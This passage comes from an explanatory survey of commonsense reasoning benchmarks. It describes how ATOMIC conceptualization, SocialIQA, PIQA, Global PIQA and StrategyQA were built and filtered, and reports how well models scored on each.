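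Researchers still use both versions. *Sentence Splitter* (2026) tests models on part of ATOMIC 2020. But language models now often write the kind of inferences that crowd workers wrote for ATOMIC. *Hey, guess what* studies what listeners infer when someone mentions an ordinary event. It takes its events from ATOMIC and uses GPT-4o to write what typically or atypically follows. *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models* (2025) uses language models both to generate ATOMIC-style inferences and to judge them.

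### Conceptualization: from events to concepts

ATOMIC's variables make a rule apply to any person, but not to any drink or any illness. "PersonX drinks tea" and "PersonX drinks coca cola" are separate events with separate answers. Conceptualization extends the rules by replacing a particular thing or event with a general concept. He and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Find a part of the event to generalize, such as "coca cola", or take the event as a whole.
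2. Replace it with a concept, which gives "PersonX drinks [beverage]".
3. Keep the inferences that usually hold for the concept. Buying the drink first applies to most beverages, but boiling water, which comes from the tea event, does not.
4. When a new event arrives, such as "PersonX drinks root beer", find its concept and apply the concept's inferences.

The last step, instantiation, closely resembles grounding a lifted rule. The difficult part is choosing a concept that suits the context. For example, Coca-Cola is both a drink and a company, but "company" is the wrong concept when someone is drinking it, and root beer is not a beer. He et al. trained models on human judgments to reject such mistakes. From ATOMIC they produced about 70,000 abstract events and 2.9 million abstract triples.

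The survey *On the Role of Entity and Event Level Conceptualization in Generalizable Reasoning* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024, revised August 2025) distinguishes concepts for things from concepts for whole events. Apples and pears, for example, are both fruit. Playing with a dog, dancing in a club and doing yoga are all relaxing events, and people usually feel happy and relaxed afterwards. If Charlie likes painting the sunset, a model can treat that as a relaxing event and infer how Charlie feels. The inference is only a default, since painting can also be frustrating. This is a limit that He and colleagues accept, noting that people say birds can fly even though they know about penguins.

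According to the survey, adding abstract triples to the training data consistently improved COMET-style models, and turning those triples back into new specific events improved them further. Conceptualization has also improved question answering, though by less. In *CAR*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023) turned ATOMIC's triples into multiple-choice questions, trained a model on them and tested it on five other datasets, including CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. Conceptualization raised the model's average accuracy from 71.8% to 73.9%.

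Most of that gain came from better distractors. The earlier method took distractors from other events more or less at random, so "have a drink" could be marked as a wrong answer to what someone wants after playing football. The new method rejected a distractor if the event it came from shared a concept with the event in the question. For example, a bar and a casino are both entertainment places, so what people want at one could not be used as a wrong answer about the other. This change alone raised the average to 73.3%, and the abstract triples added the remaining 0.6 points.

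## SocialIQA: questions about motives, reactions and next steps

In *SOCIAL IQA*, Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) turned ATOMIC's events into multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than free-text answers. Each item has a short context, a question about a person in it and three options. The right option doesn't have to be the only sensible answer, but it must be clearly better than the two distractors.

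In one item, Alex spills the food she just prepared all over the floor and makes a huge mess. The question is "What will Alex want to do next?" The options are "taste the food", "mop up" and "run around in the mess", and the labeled answer is "mop up".

### From an ATOMIC event to a question

This item began as the event "PersonX spills ___ all over the floor". A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk turned the event into an ordinary sentence, "Alex spilled food all over the floor", by adding a name, filling the blank and correcting the grammar. The task paid $0.35 per event.

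In the next task, a worker saw the sentence and a question that a program had generated from one of ATOMIC's nine relations. For the sentence about Alex, the relation was what PersonX wants to do next. The worker was told to add 7 to 25 words to the sentence, and added that Alex had just prepared the food and that it made a huge mess. The worker could also make the question more specific, and then wrote two right answers. SocialIQA therefore takes its events and question types, but not its answers, from ATOMIC.

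The nine relations produce six question types because the team grouped the relations about PersonX with the matching ones about other people. The table shows how often each type occurs in the 1,954 development items, using counts from *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2022).

| Type | Example | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants | What will Kai want to do next? | 568 | 29% |
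| Reactions | How would Robin feel afterwards? | 415 | 21% |
| Descriptions | How would you describe Alex? | 287 | 15% |
| Motivations | Why did Sydney do this? | 238 | 12% |
| Needs | What does Remy need to do before this? | 228 | 12% |
| Effects | What will happen to Sasha? | 218 | 11% |

Half of the questions are about what people want or feel after an event. About 28% concern someone other than the person who acted.

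SocialIQA is concept-based even though its questions use first names, just as CommonsenseQA is despite its example about Simon and his lawn mower. Changing Alex's name to Robin would not change the correct answer, whereas replacing Aristotle with Bill Gates in the laptop question would.

Items do occasionally name real entities. In another item, Kai borrows Will's computer to buy something from Amazon and then returns the computer. The labeled answer for what Kai will want to do next is "wait for the package". Choosing it requires knowing that Amazon delivers what it sells, which is a fact about a particular company, though one most readers would know.

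### Two sources of wrong answers

The team collected four wrong answers to each question and used two different methods to get them.

In the first method, the worker who wrote the right answers also wrote two wrong ones. These had to match the right answers in topic, length and style but be subtly wrong. Keeping the tone the same is hard, because the easiest way to make an answer wrong is often to make it unpleasant or absurd. One item, about a woman named Tracy who has just given birth, includes the option "throw her baby at the wall", which a model can reject without reading the context.

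The second method, question-switching, uses right answers to a different question as wrong answers to the original one. A worker saw the same context with a question from another ATOMIC relation and wrote two right answers to it. For Alex, the other question was what she needed to do before the spill, and the answers were "have slippery hands" and "get ready to eat".

Workers wrote question-switched answers as correct answers to a different question, so they should sound correct. They also fit the context, so a model has to use the question to reject them. For example, slippery hands might explain why Alex spilled the food, but she wouldn't want them afterwards. However, an answer to one question may also be acceptable for the other. Alex might still want to get ready to eat after spilling her food, for instance.

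To test whether question-switching preserved the tone of right answers, Sap and colleagues used a dictionary in which people had rated words on three scales. Valence is how pleasant a word is, arousal is how intense it is, and dominance is how much control it conveys. They compared the average ratings of right and wrong answers using Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the ratings:

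d = (average for right answers − average for wrong answers) / standard deviation

Question-switched answers differed from the right answers by a Cohen's d of at most 0.1 in either direction, and by convention a d below 0.2 is small. Handwritten wrong answers differed from the right ones considerably more in valence and dominance, while all three kinds of answer had similar arousal. This supports the claim that question-switching avoids the change in tone found in handwritten wrong answers.

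Question-switching can still introduce stylistic clues other than tone. In the item about Kai's purchase, the distractor "wanted to save money on shipping" is in the past tense and reads like an answer to why Kai did something, so its grammar reveals that it is wrong. *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023), which reused SocialIQA's distractors for another purpose, reports many invalid ones, such as "sad" as an answer to what someone will do next. Question-switching is a likely source of such mistakes, since "sad" would be a good answer to how that person feels.

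### Selecting the options and checking the items

The team now had two right answers and four wrong ones for each question. They picked one right answer at random and added the two wrong answers that it entailed least (those least likely to be true if it was true). If "mop up" is right, for example, "clean the floor" would be a bad distractor because mopping is a way of cleaning. CommonsenseQA had no such rule, which helps explain how "own home" could be a distractor when the label was "child's room".

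The final options can come from either method. The published item about Alex includes neither of the question-switched answers, so "taste the food" and "run around in the mess" are probably handwritten.

Three workers then answered each item, and five more answered the items intended for development and testing. The majority answer became the label, and the team discarded items without a majority. Agreement between workers was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This check was stricter than CommonsenseQA's, but Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues later found flaws in more than 28% of the development items (*Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, 2025).

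Finally, the team used a light form of adversarial filtering. They trained a neural network to recognize right answers by their style and removed the development and test items it could easily answer. Filtering the training items too made little difference to the models' scores, so they left the easy ones in. A model can therefore still learn stylistic clues during training, but these should help it less often on the test.

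The finished dataset has 37,588 items, of which 33,410 are for training, 1,954 for development and 2,224 for testing. All contexts based on the same ATOMIC event are in the same set, so an event used in training, such as Alex's spill, does not reappear in the test set with a different person's name.

### First results

In 2019, BERT-large fine-tuned on SocialIQA scored 64.5% on the test set, where chance is 33.3%. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 63.0%, and BERT-base scored 63.1% with about a third as many parameters as BERT-large. People scored 84.4% on a random sample of 900 test items, each answered by three workers who had not seen it before. BERT-large's margin over chance was therefore about 60% of the human margin.

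More training data of the same kind would have improved BERT-large's accuracy only slowly. The model beat chance after a few hundred examples, but its accuracy began to level off after about 20,000. Sap and colleagues estimated that it would need nearly a million examples to pass 80%.

Many of BERT-large's mistakes would have been sensible answers to a different question. In one item, Remy gives Skylar, a hotel concierge, some account details to check in. Asked what Remy will want to do next, the model chose "arrive at a hotel", which must already have happened, over "get the key from Skylar". In another, Aubrey loses to Alex at arm wrestling despite being older and stronger. Asked how Alex would feel, the model chose "ashamed", which suits Aubrey better, over the labelled answer, "boastful". The team suspected that the model was learning which words go together rather than working out who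 did what and when.

Training on SocialIQA improved results on other datasets, including COPA, in which a model chooses the more plausible of two causes or effects of an event. BERT-large fine-tuned only on COPA averaged 75.0% accuracy over several runs. Fine-tuning it on SocialIQA first raised the average to 80.1% and the best run from 80.8% to 83.4%. Fine-tuning it first on SWAG, a dataset of similar size, gave only 76.2%. The improvement therefore did not come just from practice with many multiple-choice questions, and BERT-large must have learned something from SocialIQA besides that dataset's artifacts.

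### How much the options give away

The team also removed parts of the input to see how much BERT-large depended on them. These are its scores on the development set:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context, question and options | 66.0% |
| Question and options | 52.7% |
| Context and options | 52.1% |
| Options only | 45.5% |

*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) points out that a model that sees only the answer options, without the context or the question, should do about as well as guessing. BERT-large scored 12 points above chance this way, so the options must contain clues to the correct answer. A system would get the same score if it knew the answers to about 18% of the questions and guessed the rest.

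Some of the clues are probably stylistic, such as the more negative tone of handwritten wrong answers or an option in a different tense from the other two. Others have more to do with meaning. It takes some common sense to know that "throw her baby at the wall" is an unlikely answer in almost any situation, but not the reasoning about a particular situation that SocialIQA is meant to test. Question-switching and the style filter did not remove all these clues.

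In the same table, adding only the question to the answer options raised BERT-large's accuracy by 7.2 points, and adding only the context raised it by 6.6. Adding both raised it by 20.5 points, much more than the two gains combined. This is evidence that the model did better on some items by relating the question to the context, as the dataset's creators intended.

More than those 20.5 points may reflect understanding. Guessing would produce most of the 45.5%, and a model may have used the context to answer some questions that it could also have answered from the options alone. The result also shows that 33.3% is a poor baseline for SocialIQA, because a fine-tuned model can score well above that without being given the context.

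### The 2022 follow-up

Three years later, Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3, a much larger model, on the development set without fine-tuning it. They were studying theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, want and feel. They gave GPT-3 up to 35 solved examples of the same question type, then calculated the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the context and question. They took the most probable option as its answer.

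GPT-3 scored 55% at best, more than 30 points below human accuracy and well below the 83% that a fine-tuned model had reached on the test set. Going from 10 to 35 examples improved its score by only one point. Larger versions of GPT-3 did only slightly better than smaller ones, so the researchers doubted that size alone would bring models to human level. But PaLM, a larger model from Google, had already scored 73% with up to five examples.

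GPT-3 was 5 to 15 points less accurate on questions about people other than the main character. In one item, Aubrey earns extra money by babysitting Tracy's children. GPT-3 predicted that Tracy would want to save up for a vacation, which is what Aubrey might do with the money. The labeled answer was that Tracy would want to let Aubrey know the help was appreciated. BERT-large made the same type of mistake about the arm wrestlers. But GPT-3 did worst on questions about what someone needed to do beforehand, which BERT-large found relatively easy, so the difficulty of a question type depends partly on the model.

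Sap and colleagues suggest that models may confuse one person with another because of the text they were trained on. Most passages follow one main character, and writers describe that character's thoughts and feelings more often than anyone else's. Reporting bias may add to the confusion. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

In March 2023 the team added results for newer models on 400 random items, this time without solved examples. GPT-4 scored 79.3% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.2%. These models saw all three options at once and answered with a letter, so their scores are not directly comparable with GPT-3's 55%. The answer format can change scores a great deal. Without solved examples, GPT-3 scored 45% when the team compared the probabilities of the options, but no better than chance when it had to choose a letter.

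GPT-4 was still 7 points less accurate on questions about people other than the main character. Its overall score may also be too high, because OpenAI reported that GPT-4's training data included part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that contains SocialIQA's development items. Sap and colleagues therefore did not conclude that GPT-4 had come close to human performance.

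## PIQA: choosing the physical method that works

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2020), short for "Physical Interaction: Question Answering", presents its dataset as a test of physical common sense, meaning what people know about the properties of everyday objects and how to use them. Most of the wrong answers are right answers with a word or two changed, so the two options look almost the same. In SocialIQA, the handwritten wrong answers often differ from the right ones in tone, which makes them easier for a model to spot.

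Each item has a goal and two solutions, one of which is correct. For the goal "How do I find something I lost on the carpet?", one solution is to put a hair net over the end of a vacuum cleaner and turn it on, and the other uses a solid seal instead of the hair net. The hair net is correct because it lets air through, so the vacuum can pull up the lost object, while keeping the object from going into the machine. A solid seal blocks the air, so the vacuum can't pick anything up.

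Other items depend on different physical properties:

| Goal | Works | Does not work | What matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make an outdoor pillow | Blow into a trash bag | Blow into a tin can | Flexibility |
| Make a hard-shelled taco | Put the filling into the shell | Put the filling onto the shell | Shape |
| Lift out an egg yolk with a squeezed water bottle | Release the bottle | Keep pushing | Suction |
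| Remove a strawberry's stem with a straw | Push from the bottom | Push from the top | Direction |

In some items both solutions would work, and the more convenient one is labeled correct. For example, to keep all the clocks in a house accurate, a person could stand by a sundial and shout the time to someone indoors, but buying digital clocks is easier.

PIQA is concept-based because its items are about general kinds of objects, such as carpets and vacuum cleaners. As in SocialIQA, there are exceptions. *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models* (2022) reproduces an item about how to turn on an iPad screen, with the volume button and the lock button as the options. Someone who had never used a similar device could not work out the answer from knowledge of physics.

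### Writing a solution and then breaking it

Bisk and colleagues first asked crowd workers to name tasks and tools without any prompt, but reporting bias spoiled the results. People thought of typical tools from the kitchen or garage, such as forks and hammers, and rarely of the hundreds of other things in their homes, such as shower curtains or sidewalk chalk.

The team therefore gave each worker a link to a page on instructables.com, a website where people post instructions for everything from cooking to car repair. The pages came from the costume, outside, craft, home, food and workshop categories. The projects often use ordinary materials in unusual ways. For example, one page included in the task instructions explained how to make three products from one sock.

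Workers were to glance at the page for inspiration rather than summarize it. They then thought of two tasks, and for each one wrote three things:

1. A goal that made sense to someone who had not seen the page.
2. A solution that worked, preferably a clever one.
3. A "trick", which was a similar solution that would lead someone to make a mistake.

The team asked workers for two tasks per page so that one would probably come from a later step in the instructions. A later step depends on what has already happened, so the worker would have to state the starting conditions precisely.

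The trick had to be subtle, and the instructions warned against obvious mistakes such as cooking with motor oil. Some workers added a negation or changed a number, while others replaced an important object or action with a related one that would not achieve the goal.

### What small edits achieve

About 60% of PIQA's solution pairs differ by only one or two words. In these pairs, the wrong solution has the same length, tone and grammar as the right one, so a model has few of the usual artifacts to exploit. Distractors written separately can differ from the right answer in all three ways.

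Small edits also make mistakes easier to interpret. If the two solutions differ only in "hair net" and "solid seal", a model that chooses wrongly has misjudged one of those items in that setting. When a model fails a CommonsenseQA question, it is often unclear whether the question or one of the five options caused the error.

But a small edit can also leave a clue. When a worker alters a sensible sentence to make it wrong, the result may sound odd whatever the goal is, as with blowing into a tin can. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco et al., 2021) tested for this type of weakness by retraining models on incomplete items. RoBERTa-large scored 78.9% with complete PIQA items and nearly as much with part of the input missing. It must therefore have answered many items without working out which solution suited the goal. Some of those answers may still have drawn on physical knowledge, since knowing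 that a tin can does not inflate is useful with or without the goal.

### Checking, filtering and size

To join the project, workers had to tell well-formed pairs of goals and solutions from badly specified ones more than 80% of the time. Other workers then tried the items, and the team removed those on which they disagreed. This often removed correctly labeled items that required expert knowledge, such as specialized woodworking terms. Unlike models, the checkers had a button that highlighted the small differences between solutions, which made their work faster and more accurate.

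The team then filtered the items with AFLite, the method introduced with WinoGrande. They fine-tuned BERT-large on 5,000 items and used it to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers. Next they trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of these lists and discarded the items whose answers the classifiers could easily predict. With this method, nobody has to know in advance what the artifacts are.

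Hugging Face lists 16,113 items for training, 1,838 for development and 3,084 for testing. Goals average 7.8 words, and right and wrong solutions both average 21.3. Across the dataset, right and wrong solutions also share at least 85% of their words in each of four classes (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), so a model gains little by learning which words tend to appear in wrong solutions.

### First results

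In 2020, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% on the test set, where chance is 50%. OpenAI's first GPT model scored 69.2% and BERT-large scored 66.8%. On the development set, people scored 94.9% and RoBERTa scored 79.2%. The human score is based on majority votes among workers who had scored at least 90% on the entry test, so an average person working alone might do worse.

BERT usually beat GPT on other benchmarks at the time. It probably came last on PIQA because the team had used BERT to choose which items to remove. Onoe and colleagues wanted to avoid this bias in CREAK.

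Bisk and colleagues then looked at development items whose solutions differ by a single word, to find out which words RoBERTa had trouble with. Its accuracy was close to chance when the differing word was "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". These words matter in many physical tasks, but their effect depends on the task. For example, pushing a straw through a strawberry forces the stem out if you push from the bottom but not from the top.

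RoBERTa found objects with many uses harder than objects with few. It scored 90% when the two solutions differed by the word "spoon" but 75% when they differed by "water", even though about 300 training items differed by that word. A spoon's usual replacements are forks, knives and toothpicks, which are sharp or have prongs. Water's replacements include milk and alcohol, and whether they work depends on which of water's properties the task needs. Accuracy on the verb "freeze" was lower still, at 66%.

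RoBERTa also did better when the right solution was the usual one. It answered correctly that paper liners protect a muffin pan. But when the goal was to add feet to a coaster, it chose strapping a board underneath over gluing on four slices of a glue stick. A person who has never heard of the idea can still picture the slices and see that they would work.

RoBERTa did slightly worse as the two solutions became more different, so small edits do not make every item harder. They are useful mainly because they remove clues and isolate mistakes.

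### Should physical knowledge come from interaction?

Bisk and colleagues built PIQA partly to support the view that language alone is a limited source of knowledge about the world. They note that infants group objects by their physical properties before they learn to speak. They also point to reporting bias, since hardly anyone writes that a toothpick is a bad tool for applying eyeshadow.

The PIQA team expected that someone might eventually match human accuracy by finding a large amount of similar text and fine-tuning a model heavily on it, but wrote that this was "very much *not the point*". They thought knowledge should come from interacting with the world, and language should then be used to communicate it.

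This argument's prediction that models trained on text will struggle with physical questions has not held up well. Later models score much higher on PIQA, though some of its labels are wrong. Models also do well on newer questions that they had not trained on. Qwen 2.5, a text-only model released in 2024, averaged 88.7% on two-option questions in Western European languages from Global PIQA, a successor released in 2025. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 103 of Global PIQA's harder, four-option questions correctly in English. Gemini's training included images and video, though it has no experience of handling objects.

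Reporting bias may be weaker in instructions than in other writing. Instructions have to spell out steps that a storyteller would skip, and Instructables is a large collection of text about unusual uses for ordinary objects. Memorization could also explain models' scores. Branco and colleagues report that OpenAI found 29% of PIQA overlapped with GPT-3's training text, but that removing the overlapping items lowered accuracy by only 3%. Memorization therefore explains little of GPT-3's score, although artifacts may explain more.

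The claim about where knowledge *should* come from is harder to test with PIQA, because every item is text and the model only chooses between two descriptions. A model that knows to release the bottle may still be unable to control a robot hand well enough to lift the yolk without breaking it. Text-trained models also arguably learn from interaction at second hand, since the people who wrote about vacuum cleaners had used them.

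### Global PIQA

Vacuum cleaners, muffin pans and hard taco shells are familiar in American homes but not everywhere. For *Global PIQA*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2025) asked people around the world to write items about their own surroundings. More than 350 people took part, and the current version covers 141 language varieties, counting dialects and different scripts separately.

Most of the writers were language-technology researchers, who received co-authorship instead of pay. They wrote items that an average native speaker could answer, each with a prompt and two solutions, as in PIQA. The organizers encouraged them to use local foods, objects, customs and folklore. The Finnish items include saunas and log cabins, the Dutch items include chocolate sprinkles on bread, and some of the Lingala items involve cassava preparation and river transport. One team read its items aloud to parents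 and grandparents to check that the wording sounded natural.

Nearly all the teams drafted their items by hand. Sixteen of the 132 teams in the first version used language models for drafts, and the two that reported how many drafts they kept had kept 15% and 22%. Native speakers checked every item, and most of the selected ones went through a second review. After that review, 7% of the items were changed, and 22 Malayalam items that made no sense were replaced.

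The main test has 100 items per variety, and about 60% of them are culturally specific. The organizers counted an item as culturally specific if, for example, it used a word that does not translate well into English, described a local tradition, or had an answer that probably varies by region. This share is higher than the 41% in the full collection because the organizers selected such items first. Many of the culturally specific items mention a local dish or custom but can be answered from the rest of the text, so the share that tests local knowledge is smaller.

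The locally written items differ between languages, so a low score in one language may only mean that its items are harder. To allow a direct comparison, the team added questions written in English without cultural references. Gemini models translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. The table gives the highest accuracy any model reached in each of eight languages.

| Language | Translated questions (chance 25%) | Locally written items (chance 50%) | Culturally specific share of local items |
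|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 96% | 13% |
| Hindi (Devanagari script) | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Greek | 98% | 90% | 100% |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 91% |
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 53% |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 40% |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 83% |
| Ekpeye | 32% | 70% | 67% |

Ekpeye, Idoma and Isoko are spoken in Nigeria. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered the English version of every translated question but only 32% of the Ekpeye versions, which is not clearly better than guessing. The questions are the same, so its low score in Ekpeye reflects very limited comprehension of the language rather than missing physical knowledge.

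In Lingala and Malagasy, by contrast, models answer most of the translated questions correctly, so they understand the languages fairly well, but they do much worse on the local items. Missing local knowledge is a likely reason, though the local items may also be less clear. With 100 items, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Native speakers who tried items in 12 varieties averaged 95%. On the two Mandarin tests, native speakers scored 95% and 93%, while the best models scored 94% and 90%. Differences that small may be due to chance.

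These items weaken the claim that everyone shares the same physical knowledge. A solid seal blocks air in every country, but people learn which objects let air through by using those around them. Someone who has never seen a hard taco shell may not know whether the filling goes into it or onto it, and a reader in Texas may also be unsure how to prepare cassava. Chang and colleagues therefore treat common sense as what most people in a community know.

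They also widened the subject between versions, from physical common sense to common sense in general, including social customs and the locations of cities and famous monuments. A question about where a particular monument stands is entity-based, even if everyone in the country could answer it, while a question about a local dish is still concept-based because it concerns a kind of food.

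## StrategyQA: yes/no questions whose steps are left unstated

StrategyQA, the earliest of the four entity-based datasets, has 2,780 yes/no questions that take several steps to answer but do not mention those steps. Each question comes with a list of the steps, called a decomposition, and Wikipedia paragraphs that support them. Researchers can use these to test separately whether a model finds the facts it needs and whether it draws the right conclusion from them.

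### What counts as a strategy question

The questions "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" and "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" both have the answer "no", and both depend on the same comparison of dates. The second question states this comparison, but a reader of the first has to realize that dates matter. Geva and colleagues call questions of the first type strategy questions and require them to have four properties.

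| Property | Requirement | A question that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step | The answer takes at least two steps | "Was Barack Obama born in the United States?" |
| Implicit | The wording does not give the steps away | "Are sharks faster than crabs?" |
| Feasible | Wikipedia has the facts for every step | Whether Justin Bieber owns a Zune (an old music player) |
| Definite | The answer is clear, or at least very likely | "Does chocolate taste better than vanilla?" |

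"Implicit" is the hardest of these to define. Geva and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a question is explicit if someone can write out its steps using only the question's own words, other forms of those words, and small function words such as "how" and "the". The shark question can be split into "How fast are sharks?" and "How fast are crabs?", so it is explicit. The steps for the Aristotle question need new words about living and inventing, so it is implicit. The two questions about Aristotle need exactly the same reasoning, so under this rule whether a question is implicit depends on its wording.

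A "definite" answer can have exceptions. Geva and colleagues would accept "no" as the answer to whether wood conducts electricity, even though damp wood can. ATOMIC's triples are also defaults that allow exceptions.

The dataset is less purely entity-based than the question in its paper's title suggests. The subjects that inspired the questions fall into 609 Wikidata categories. The two largest, humans and taxa (groups of organisms), together cover a quarter of the data. A question inspired by a taxon is usually about a kind of animal or plant. One example, from the Allen Institute for AI's dataset page, is whether a honey bee can sting a human more than once, which would fit in a concept-based dataset. "Would Garfield enjoy a trip to Italy?" is closer to the entity-based type, since it helps to know what that particular cartoon cat likes to eat.

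### From a Wikipedia title to a question

A writer on Amazon Mechanical Turk received the title of a Wikipedia page, such as "silk", a short description, and a required answer of yes or no. The writer then used background knowledge and web searches to write a strategy question about that subject with that answer.

The team chose popular pages, measured by how many people had edited them and how many other pages linked to them, so that writers would recognize the subjects. The CREAK team later reused this list. A program picked the answer each question had to have, favoring whichever was rarer so far. This kept the answers roughly balanced, with about 47% of the questions labeled "yes."

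Writers also listed the facts needed to answer their question. Given the title "Black Sea" and the answer "no", one wrote "Can sunlight travel to the deepest part of the Black Sea?" and listed the facts that the sea is up to 2,212 meters deep and that sunlight does not get below 1,000 meters. Listing the facts made writers think through their reasoning and gave the team something to review.

The team used 1,799 titles, allowed at most five questions per title and kept recruiting new writers, because someone who writes many questions tends to repeat the same trick. Even so, only 29 people wrote the whole dataset: 23 wrote the 2,290 training questions and the other six wrote the 490 test questions. Using different writers for the two sets avoids the problem with writers' habits that affected CommonsenseQA's random split, but it makes the test score depend on what six people thought was a good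 question.

### The penguin in Miami: steps and evidence

A second worker saw the question, its answer and the writer's facts, and wrote the decomposition. Some steps are retrieval steps, which look up a fact, and others are operations, which do something with earlier answers, such as comparing two numbers. The symbol "#1" stands for the answer to step 1. The decomposition for "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" has three steps:

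1. Where do penguins usually live?
2. Which features of #1 suit them?
3. Does Miami offer everything listed in #2?

The answer to the first step is roughly the cold coasts of the Southern Hemisphere. Replacing "#1" with that answer turns the second step into a question about what penguins get from those coasts, such as cold water. The third step is both a retrieval step and an operation, since it requires finding a fact about Miami's climate and checking each condition against it. Miami is warm, so the answer is "no".

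The question is implicit because it does not state where penguins live or what they need. Answering it also requires the unstated commonsense assumption that animals are usually uncommon in places that lack what they need. The word "common" keeps the answer definite, since a penguin in a Miami zoo would not change it. The question combines concept-based and entity-based reasoning, because a penguin is a kind of animal and Miami is a particular city.

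Some workers wrote decompositions with steps that nobody could answer. For the Aristotle question, one could ask "What items did Aristotle use?" and then check whether a laptop was among them, but no source lists everything Aristotle used. The team therefore had workers name a Wikipedia page where they would expect to find the answer to each step.

Three more workers then searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia and attached paragraphs to each retrieval step. They often chose different ones. For the step about how deep sunlight reaches, one worker picked a paragraph from the page "Deep sea" and the other two picked one from "Photic zone". The average overlap between two workers' choices was 0.43, measured as the number of paragraphs both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. This complicates the scoring of a search system, which may find a good paragraph that none of the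 workers chose.

In all, 19 people wrote decompositions and 54 matched evidence. A full example cost $4, about twelve times as much as a CommonsenseQA question.

### The two-group filter

Before a question went on to the second worker, it had to get past two groups of models:

- Five fixed models tried every question. If at least four of them answered correctly, the team rejected it as too easy.
- Three other models were in continual training on the questions collected so far, with an update after every 1,000. If all three answered correctly, the team rejected the question, on the grounds that they might be exploiting a pattern in the writers' work.

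A filter like this also rejects some questions by luck. Suppose a question is so hard that every model just flips a coin. There are 32 equally likely outcomes for five flips, and in six of them at least four flips come out right. For three flips, one outcome in eight has all of them right. If the models are independent, then:

P(rejected by the fixed group) = (5 + 1) / 32 = 18.75%

P(rejected by the retrained group) = 1 / 8 = 12.5%

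P(kept) = (1 − 0.1875) × (1 − 0.125) ≈ 71%

So the filter would throw out 29% of the questions that no model could answer. It would also make the rest look harder than they are. The five fixed models would average only 42% on the remaining questions, because the filter would have removed those that the most models guessed correctly. If the models guessed again at random, they would average 50%.

The models were far from independent. All of them were versions of the language model RoBERTa, and the three retrained models began as copies of three of the fixed ones. The fixed models differed mainly in the other datasets they had trained on, but four of the five had trained on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions. Models this similar tend to be right or wrong together, which makes a unanimous vote more likely. If all eight always gave the same answer, the filter would reject half of the coin-flip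 questions instead of 29%.

The team rejected 3,305 questions (54%) and accepted 2,835. They later dropped 55 of the accepted questions because a decomposer marked the answer as wrong, which left 2,780. Geva and colleagues see the high rejection rate as a sign that good strategy questions are hard to write. That is plausible, but identical models would produce a rate almost as high by guessing, so the rate is weak evidence of how many rejected questions were actually easy.

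### How good the questions are

Two of the researchers each read 100 training questions and judged 81% to be both implicit and multi-step, as the definition requires. Most of the others required several steps but revealed them in the wording. The researchers also checked the labels of 100 questions, using the web, and agreed with 94% and disagreed with 2%. The remaining 4% were ambiguous or had no answer they could find.

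The team made these judgments about its own dataset, but one check involved outside workers. Two people independently decomposed the same 50 questions. They followed the same line of reasoning in 44 cases, and their final steps led to the same answer in all 50. The steps are therefore reasonably stable, even though a question can have more than one valid decomposition.

The questions did less well on feasibility, the required property (one of four) that Wikipedia covers what the answer depends on. For 100 questions, the researchers read the paragraphs that a single worker had matched to the steps and found them sufficient for 79. They thought Wikipedia probably contained the evidence for 12 of the other 21 questions but not for the remaining nine. So roughly one strategy question in ten may not be feasible.

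The questions are varied and short, averaging just under ten words. In a sample of 100, only 10% compare dates, like the one about Aristotle. Another 13% involve physical reasoning, such as whether human nails can carve a statue out of quartz, while 11% involve biology and 10% history. An example of a rarer type is "Can Larry King's ex-wives form a water polo team?" Answering it requires counting the American talk show host's ex-wives and looking up the size of a team.

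### First results

The StrategyQA researchers answered 100 of the questions themselves, using Wikipedia, and scored 87%. This human score is therefore not comparable with those of crowd workers on the concept-based datasets. The researchers needed only 1.25 searches per question on average. Most of their 13 mistakes came from failing to find the evidence, and the rest from ambiguous questions.

The table shows how RoBERTa did on the test set in 2021 with different kinds of help. The team had first trained it on three other question-answering datasets. Without that training, it scored 53.6% even with search results, no better than always answering "no".

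| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers "no") | 53.9% |
| The question | 63.6% |
| The question and the results of searching for it | 63.6% |
| The question and the results of searching for each human-written step | 62.0% |
| The question and the correct paragraphs | 70.7% |
| The correct paragraphs and the last step, with a model's answers to the earlier steps filled in | 72.0% |

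Search results did not improve accuracy at all. The search system matched keywords, and its top ten results contained only 17% of the paragraphs that workers had chosen as evidence. This follows from the design of the questions, since a search for "penguin" and "Miami" is not especially likely to find a paragraph about the habitat penguins need. Searching with the human-written steps raised the share to 28%, which was still too low to improve accuracy. The researchers themselves found 51% of the paragraphs without seeing the steps and 59% with them.

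Giving RoBERTa the correct paragraphs raised its accuracy by 7 points, or about 35 of the 490 test questions, so missing facts explain some of its mistakes. Even with these paragraphs, it scored 16 points below the researchers. Much of that gap is probably due to RoBERTa failing to draw the conclusion from the text, but some must come from the paragraphs themselves, since one worker's selection was incomplete for about a fifth of the questions.

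The published abstract gives a different figure for the best model, about 66%, which matches no row of the paper's results table and may be left over from an earlier draft. In the table, the best score without human-written steps or human-chosen paragraphs is 63.6%, which is the figure to cite for a model working on its own. The scores with human-chosen paragraphs are 65.2%, 70.7% and 72.0%. The 65.2% is for a version that received the last step without the earlier answers filled in.

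### Is working out the steps the hard part?

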